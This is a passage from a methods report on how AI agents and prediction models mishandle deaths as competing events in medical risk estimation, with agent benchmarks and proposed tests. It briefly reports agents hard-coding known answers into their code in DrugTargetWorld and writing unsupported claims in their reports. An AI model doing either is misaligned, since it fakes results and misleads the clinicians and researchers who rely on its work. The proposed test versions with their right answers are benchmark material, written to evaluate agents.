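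Accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. For questions about how variables affect the outcome, it was 51.0% with statistical language and 32.8% with everyday business language. A doctor who asks how many patients will need dialysis, without mentioning competing risks, may also get a less accurate answer. When Jia and colleagues gave the models ready-made summaries and charts of fitted effects, accuracy on these questions rose to 68.0%, and most of the gap between the two wordings disappeared.

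None of the four benchmarks reports a separate score for handling competing events. High scores on them are therefore compatible with censoring every death.

### Constraining the agent with protocols and checks

The London study suggests that a written plan is not enough, because the agent can ignore part of it. Some newer systems break the work into stages or automatically compare the code with the plan.

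*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Mayo Clinic in which an agent carries out studies that emulate a target trial. The agent interprets the protocol, finds the right tables, assigns treatment groups and time zero, applies the eligibility rules and analyses the outcomes. At each stage, the software gives the agent instructions for that step, such as whether a prescription order or the administration of a drug marks the start of treatment. The software also passes on earlier decisions, so that the agent does not use one start date for eligibility and another for follow-up.

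The researchers tested the system on 24 study protocols in three complicated artificial databases, running each combination twice. A run counted as correct only if all five required outputs matched the reference, including the list of patients and the number excluded at each step. Every run included one clarification of the protocol.

| How the agent received local instructions | Correct runs |
|---|---|
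| Selected for each stage | 137 of 144 (95.1%) |
| Found by searching the same collection | 87 of 144 (60.4%) |
| No local instructions | 0 of 144 |

In a simple database, selecting instructions by stage gave no advantage over using a search (44 of 48 runs were correct, against 45 with the search). The benefit therefore seems to come from helping the agent work through complicated hospital data.

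The researchers also adapted two other agent systems to the largest database. One of them, HealthFlow, wrote code that ran in 41 of 48 attempts but delivered a correct set of outputs only once. In 23 of those 41 attempts, the list of patients was empty. Code that runs without an error is therefore very weak evidence that the study is correct.

VirtualTrialHarness can carry out competing-risk analyses, but its benchmark covers only the choice of data and the construction of the cohort. The 95.1% result is evidence that the agent can usually find the right patients and start their follow-up on the right day, but not that it handles deaths during follow-up correctly.

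*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent fill in a structured specification before it writes any code. The specification names the outcome, the start of follow-up, the statistical method and the role of each variable. Software then checks whether the code follows the specification, including the rules for outcomes and censoring, and sends specific errors back for repair. A final check removes or rewrites statements in the report that the results do not support.

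The researchers compared ProCARE with two general coding agents on 36 tasks that used records from 1,295 patients with liver cancer:

| | ProCARE | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that ran successfully | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| Unsupported claims in the report | 6% | 14% | 16% |

Most of the benefit was in the reports. Without the final check, 26% of ProCARE's claims were unsupported, although its code ran just as often. Unsupported claims also fell from 9% when the user gave only a goal to 3% when the user also specified the method.

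These figures probably favour ProCARE somewhat, because the researchers scored all the systems partly on the kinds of constraints that ProCARE enforces. Fan and colleagues caution that passing the checks does not show that a study has controlled for confounding or supports a causal conclusion.

The same limit applies to deaths. Fan and colleagues' list of variable roles includes exposure, outcome, censoring and confounder, but not competing event. An agent that must give a date of death one of these roles may well choose censoring. The software would then confirm that the code censors every death, as the specification requires.

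## How to test whether a model or agent handles death correctly

To check whether a specification or model wrongly censors deaths, a tester needs data with a known answer or a pattern that every correct method must produce. The constant-rate example, with a disease hazard of 0.05 a year and a death hazard of 0.15 a year, provides both.

### Tests for prediction models

| Test | Required result | Published use |
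|---|---|---|
| Coherence | For each patient, the risks of all events and the probability of having none add up to 100% | Austin and colleagues, on pairs of Fine–Gray models |
| Calibration | Predicted risks match cumulative incidence, including among old and frail patients | Ramspek and colleagues, by age; the Dundee team, by age and other illnesses |
| Recoding | Relabelling deaths as censored raises the predictions where mortality is high | Jeanselme and his co-authors, on four models; Barberio, on insurance claims |
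| More deaths | Raising only the death hazard lowers the disease risk | Barberio, to measure the error and not to pass or fail a model |
| More departures | Raising only the rate of moving away leaves the disease risk unchanged | None of the studies described here; a proposal |

### Coherence

In the constant-rate example, the five-year probabilities add up to 100% if the analyst counts deaths as events and to 111.7% if the analyst doesn't. The tester should add up the probabilities for each patient, because an average can hide the failures. When Austin and colleagues fitted two Fine–Gray models to data on heart attack patients, the total exceeded 100% for only 4.9% of the patients.

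The probabilities can add up to slightly more than 100% because of how a program calculates event-free survival. Some programs multiply proportions, as in the Kaplan–Meier method, and others exponentiate the negative sum of the hazards. For the ten patients in the first section, multiplying gives 20%, 30% and 50%, which add up to 100%. The exponential gives 20.4%, 30.3% and 52.4%, which add up to 103.1%, although both calculations count deaths as events. Sierra and colleagues multiply to avoid this excess. The difference is negligible with thousands of patients.

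A model can easily pass this test without handling death correctly. A model that accounts only for the disease predicts a 22.1% risk of it and a 77.9% chance of staying free of it, which add up to 100%. DeepHit's probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever labels its developers used. The tester should require a predicted risk of death and compare the predicted event-free share with the Kaplan–Meier estimate for "disease or death, whichever comes first". That outcome has no competing events, so the estimate is sound if the records include the deaths and censoring is uninformative. In this example, the estimate would be 36.8%, far below the model's 77.9%.

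### Calibration by age and frailty

Predictions need to be compared with cumulative incidence, as described in the section on kidney failure, within subgroups as well as across the whole population. Suppose the frail half of a population has a death hazard of 0.15 and the other half 0.03, with the same disease hazard in both. Their true five-year risks of disease are 15.8% and 20.6%. A model that accounts for death as a competing risk but has no data on frailty predicts 18.2% for everyone. Its observed-to-expected ratio is 1.00 overall, but 0.87 in the frail half and 1.13 in the other.

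The groups have to be large enough to show this. With 500 frail patients, the 95% confidence interval around 15.8% runs from 12.6% to 19.0%, which includes the wrong prediction. With 2,000 patients, it runs from 14.2% to 17.4%.

Many databases have no measure of frailty. For these, the tester could sort patients by their predicted risk of dying before the outcome occurs. According to the formula that Jeanselme and his co-authors derived, a model that censors deaths makes its largest relative errors in the patients with the highest risk.

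Calibration can also vary with the level of risk. In the breast cancer data that Sierra and colleagues used, every model had a ratio close to 1 at five years. But DeSurv's predictions were too low for patients in the middle of the risk range, and the random survival forest's tended to be too high for those at the top. DeepHit's calibration got worse at later times. The ranking of the models also depended on the prediction horizon, so the tester should choose the horizon before seeing any results.

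To see whether a calibration error would change treatment, the tester can calculate the net benefit. At a treatment threshold $p$, it is

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a treatment threshold of 20%, treating one person unnecessarily does a quarter as much harm as finding one future case does good. A model that censors deaths predicts a 22.1% risk for the frail half, so doctors would treat all of them. Of every 100, 15.8 would get the disease and 84.2 would not, which gives a net benefit of 15.8 − 84.2/4, or −5.2 per 100 people. Treating nobody would be better, since its net benefit is zero. But a tester who also censored the deaths would count 22.1 future cases and get +2.6, so the model would look useful.

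### Recoding deaths as censored

One test is to train the model twice on the same patients, once with deaths labelled as events and once with every death relabelled as censoring. If the predictions stay the same in a group where many people die, the code has probably lost the death labels.

The test needs a group with high mortality, such as the oldest patients in Barberio's claims data. Recoding should raise the five-year risk by 6.3 percentage points when the death hazard is 0.15, but by only 0.5 points when it is 0.01, and random variation could hide an increase that small.

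The direction of the change matters too, because recoding deaths as censored should raise the predictions. Suppose a developer deletes everyone who died without the disease before training the model. Of the remaining 52.6% of people, 30.0% get the disease, so the model predicts a risk of 30.0%. If the tester recodes the deaths as censored, those people stay in the data and the prediction falls to 22.1%. A test that checked only whether the predictions changed would miss this error.

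Training the same neural network twice from different random starting points gives slightly different predictions. The tester should therefore train each version several times and check that the predicted risks, not the C-index, differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

### Raising the death hazard

A perturbation test changes one feature of the data and checks whether the result responds as theory predicts. The reasoning here comes from the hypothetical cancer treatment that Sierra and colleagues describe. To turn it into a test, the tester simulates two populations with a disease hazard of 0.05 and death hazards of 0.15 and 0.30, then trains the same method on each. The correct five-year risk in the first population is still 15.8%. In the second it is

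$$ \frac{0.05}{0.35}\left(1-e^{-0.35\times5}\right)=11.8\%$$

A method that censors deaths gives 22.1% both times. With 10,000 people in each population, a correct method will give an estimate within about 0.7 points of the true value 19 times out of 20, so it is very unlikely to miss a four-point drop by chance.

The estimate must also fall to the right value. The crude correction from the section on heart risk scores, which multiplies the 22.1% by the probability of surviving five years, gives 10.4% and then 4.9%. These estimates fall as deaths increase, but both are far too low.

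Some methods pass this test but make the opposite mistake. If people also move away at a rate of 0.10 a year, an analyst might count everyone who dies or moves as disease-free. The table adds a population in which twice as many people move.

| Death hazard | Rate of moving away | Correct risk | Deaths censored | Everyone who leaves counted as disease-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 15.8% | 22.1% | 12.9% |
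| 0.30 | 0.10 | 11.8% | 22.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 15.8% | 22.1% | 10.8% |

The estimate in the last column falls when deaths double, as it should, but it also falls when moves double, which should not affect it.

The contrast is sharper for a risk factor that raises both the disease hazard and the death hazard. Putter and colleagues point out that such a factor may not raise the probability of the disease. Suppose it raises the disease hazard from 0.05 to 0.06 and the death hazard from 0.15 to 0.30. The true risk of disease falls from 15.8% to 13.9%, but censoring deaths makes it appear to rise from 22.1% to 25.9%.

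These tests examine a training method, so they are of little use for a finished score that can't be refitted. Calibration in real patients is the better test for such a score. The simulated deaths must be independent of the disease. Otherwise even the censored estimate can fall as mortality rises, as it did in one of Barberio's simulations.

### A test for agents

This proposed test checks whether an agent can find the deaths in its data and then count them. The agent receives simulated insurance or hospital records and a plain question, such as how many of 1,000 people with newly diagnosed diabetes will develop heart failure within five years. The simulation uses the hazards from the constant-rate example, and in most versions people also leave their insurer at a rate of 0.10 a year.

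| Version | What the records show | Right answer | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled deaths | A date for every death | 15.8% | 22.1%, 12.9% |
| Hospital deaths only | Discharge status for the 35% of deaths that occur in hospital, with a note giving that percentage; other deaths look like the end of enrolment | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| Disenrolment only | Every death looks like the end of enrolment; a note says that 60% of a random sample of departures were deaths | 15.8% | 22.1%, 12.9% |
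| No trace of death | No deaths and no enrolment dates; a note says that the system records all care and that nobody moves away | 15.8% | Above 22.1% |
| Few deaths | As many departures as in "labelled deaths", but almost all of them are moves | 22.1% | 12.9% |
| Not identifiable | As in "disenrolment only", but without the note | 12.9% to 22.1% | Any single figure |

In "hospital deaths only", the agent can divide the visible death rate by 0.35 to estimate the full rate, then work out that about half of the other departures were deaths. If it censors all of those departures instead, it gets 19.6%.

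In "No trace of death", if nobody moves away and the system records every diagnosis, the agent can divide the number of people with heart failure by the number who started, without knowing who died. An agent that ends each person's follow-up at their last record entry gets more than 22.1%, because it censors the dead and discards the healthy months after each survivor's last visit.

The "Few deaths" test is meant to catch agents that use competing-risk methods whenever they see patient data. If such an agent treats every departure from the study as a competing event, it reports 12.9% instead of the correct 22.1%. If it fits a Fine–Gray model with only the few real deaths as competing events, it gets the right number, so the tester has to read the code and explanation to detect the habit. Using that model here is unnecessary but harmless, though it would be an error to claim that deaths changed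 the result.

In the "not identifiable" version, the true risk is 19.7% if 20% of departures were deaths and 14.3% if 80% were. The records are the same in both cases, so an agent that reports one figure is guessing, even if that figure is 15.8%. The agent should give the range, explain that the range assumes people who moved resemble those who stayed, and ask for death records. In a similar *SLEUTHBENCH* item, Jia and colleagues add a very rare group to a table and ask whether there is enough evidence to say anything about it.

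### Building the datasets

Jia and colleagues used a separate program to check that each planted pattern was detectable and that no other pattern made the answer ambiguous. For the death test, a similar program would calculate the right answer and the wrong answers a model is likely to give, and reject any dataset in which a wrong answer was too close to the right one to tell them apart.

Numerical answers were accepted if they were within 5% of the reference, which here means 15.0% to 16.6%. The reference should come from the tester's own analysis of the same dataset, because a correct estimate from 10,000 patients can differ from the theoretical 15.8% by about 0.8 points through chance alone. Testers should also vary the hazards and generate new patients each time. Otherwise, a model could learn the answers from published copies of the test.

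### Four separate scores

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Number | Compare it with the reference or, in the "not identifiable" version, compare both ends of the range |
| Estimand | Check whether the agent states how its estimate treats people who die first |
| Code | Run the agent's code on new patients with twice the death hazard, and check the new result |
| Disclosure | Check whether the agent reports the number of deaths, the number of people whose fate is unknown and its assumption about them |

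A single total score would hide important differences. An agent that reports 22.1% as the risk if nobody died first has described its number correctly but has not answered the question. A reader could notice this problem much more easily than if the agent had called 22.1% "the five-year risk".

Running the agent's code again on new patients catches correct answers that the agent did not calculate, such as the protein names that two small models wrote directly into their code in *DrugTargetWorld*. In the "labelled deaths" version, the result should fall from 15.8% for the original patients to 11.8% for the new ones. If the code still prints 15.8%, the agent fails the code score even though its original answer was correct.

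The tester can score the number and the code automatically. The other two scores require a person or another language model to read the report, unless the agent has to fill in a form. Jia and colleagues combined automatic checks with a language model for answers that needed interpretation.

### With and without a hint

Each dataset should come with two versions of the question. One mentions only heart failure, as a doctor's question might, and the other adds that some patients will die first and that the estimate should allow for this. An agent that succeeds only with this hint can do the analysis but doesn't recognise when to do it. A standing instruction from the hospital might solve that. An agent that fails even with the hint needs better code or a better model.

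The hint could also mislead an agent. If an agent answers the "few deaths" version correctly without the hint but incorrectly with it, it is following the wording instead of checking the data. Wording made a modest difference overall in *SLEUTHBENCH*, where models answered 67.1% of questions correctly when the wording was statistical and 62.1% when it used business language.

The test has six versions, each in two wordings, so running every combination 20 times takes 240 runs per agent. An agent that succeeds in ten of the 20 runs for a combination could still have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. Each run should use new patients, because an agent can be consistently wrong about a single dataset, as in the London eye study.

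### Plasmode simulation

Fully simulated patients are tidier than real ones. Plasmode simulation keeps real patients' characteristics and simulates only what happens to them:

1. The researcher takes a group of real patients and fits one model for the disease hazard and another for the death hazard.
2. The researcher changes one part of these models, for example by doubling the death hazard.
3. A program draws patients at random from the real group and uses the changed models to simulate when each one falls ill, dies or leaves.
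4. The researcher runs the method under test and compares its estimate with the risk in the simulated population.

This approach keeps age, illnesses and prescriptions related as they are in the real data, which is hard to imitate by hand. Barberio used it in her second simulation, described in the section on claims data. It would also give an agent test real codes and real gaps. Jia and colleagues similarly planted patterns in real tables, though none of the tables contained patient data.

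Simulated deaths depend only on characteristics in the records. Unrecorded frailty may raise the risk of both death and heart failure, but the simulation will omit that link unless the researcher adds it. If the original database misses deaths, the simulated death rate will be too low as well. The simulation can also favour a method that resembles the models used to create the data, so a Cox model will probably do well on patients whose hazards came from a Cox model.

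### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the researcher knows there is no effect. For instance, a researcher studying statins and cancer might repeat the analysis with an outcome that statins cannot influence. If statins still appear to prevent that outcome, something in the design or data is producing a false result.

Negative controls can detect immortal time. In the earlier drug example, a researcher who knew the drug did nothing would recognise the gap between users and non-users as an error.

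They are a poor test of how an analysis handles competing deaths, and can even lead researchers to the wrong method. In the first smoking example, smoking left the dementia hazard unchanged, but the true risks differed because more smokers died before developing dementia. Only censoring the deaths made the estimated risks equal, so a researcher who expected no difference would choose the method that overstates the risk in both groups.

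A negative control has to match the estimand. In that example, dementia could serve as a negative control for a cause-specific hazard ratio, but not for cumulative incidence, because smoking changes the cumulative incidence of dementia.

### Linkage to a death registry

The most direct check on real data is to hide the deaths from the agent and compare its results with a registry afterwards. The tester can then see how many deaths the agent found, how many living people it counted as dead, and how far its estimated risk was from the risk calculated with the registry. Barberio compared risks this way by analysing the same patients with and without their recorded deaths, although a person did the analysis rather than an agent.

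A registry can miss deaths, so an agent may be right about a death that the registry lacks. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong if they make the same wrong assumption about people who moved away, even when the death records are complete.

An agent could match every death certificate to the right patient and still censor all of those patients at death, so the tester should compare the estimated risks as well as the lists of dead patients.

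### What TRIPOD+AI requires

Most readers of a paper cannot run these tests, so they depend on what the paper reports. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what studies of prediction models should describe, whether the models use regression or machine learning. None of its 27 checklist items mentions censoring or competing events.

The longer *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) does mention censoring and competing risks, under item 12e on performance measures. When a model predicts the time to an event, authors should describe how they accounted for censoring and, "if applicable", how they handled competing risks. Because this item concerns evaluation, authors could explain how their calibration plot treats deaths without saying how they labelled deaths during training. Item 12c requires them to name the type of model, and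 a statistician can often work out the labelling from that, but not if the model is described only as a "neural network".

Other items help indirectly. Authors should report the prediction horizon, the end date and length of follow-up, results for important subgroups, and the numbers of participants who did and did not have the outcome. Someone who died before having the outcome counts as not having had it, so a paper can report both numbers without reporting any deaths.

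*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a tool for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist. A high score would not mean that a model handles death well. If researchers validated the kidney failure equation with deaths censored and said so clearly, they would satisfy item 12e and still publish a misleading result. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is not meant for judging quality, and refer readers to PROBAST for that.

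### What PROBAST+AI requires

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated that tool. Assessors answer 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Question 4.3 is the same in both parts: "Were participants with missing or censored data handled appropriately in the analysis?" None of the 34 questions mentions competing events.

Question 4.6 of the 2019 version did list competing risks, along with censoring, among the data complexities that researchers needed to account for properly. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer models, used that version.

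An experienced assessor can still catch the error with the new wording, because a model that censors competing deaths has not handled its censored data appropriately. The danger is that an assessor will see that the researchers used a survival method, check that it allows for censoring and answer "yes". Moons and colleagues say the long explanatory document from 2019 remains the background to the new tool, and that users can assess further aspects of a study.

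The two questions proposed here would close the gap in both checklists. The first is how many people died before they could have the outcome. The second is whether the researchers counted those deaths as events or as censoring, both in training and in testing. Authors could answer these questions in two sentences.
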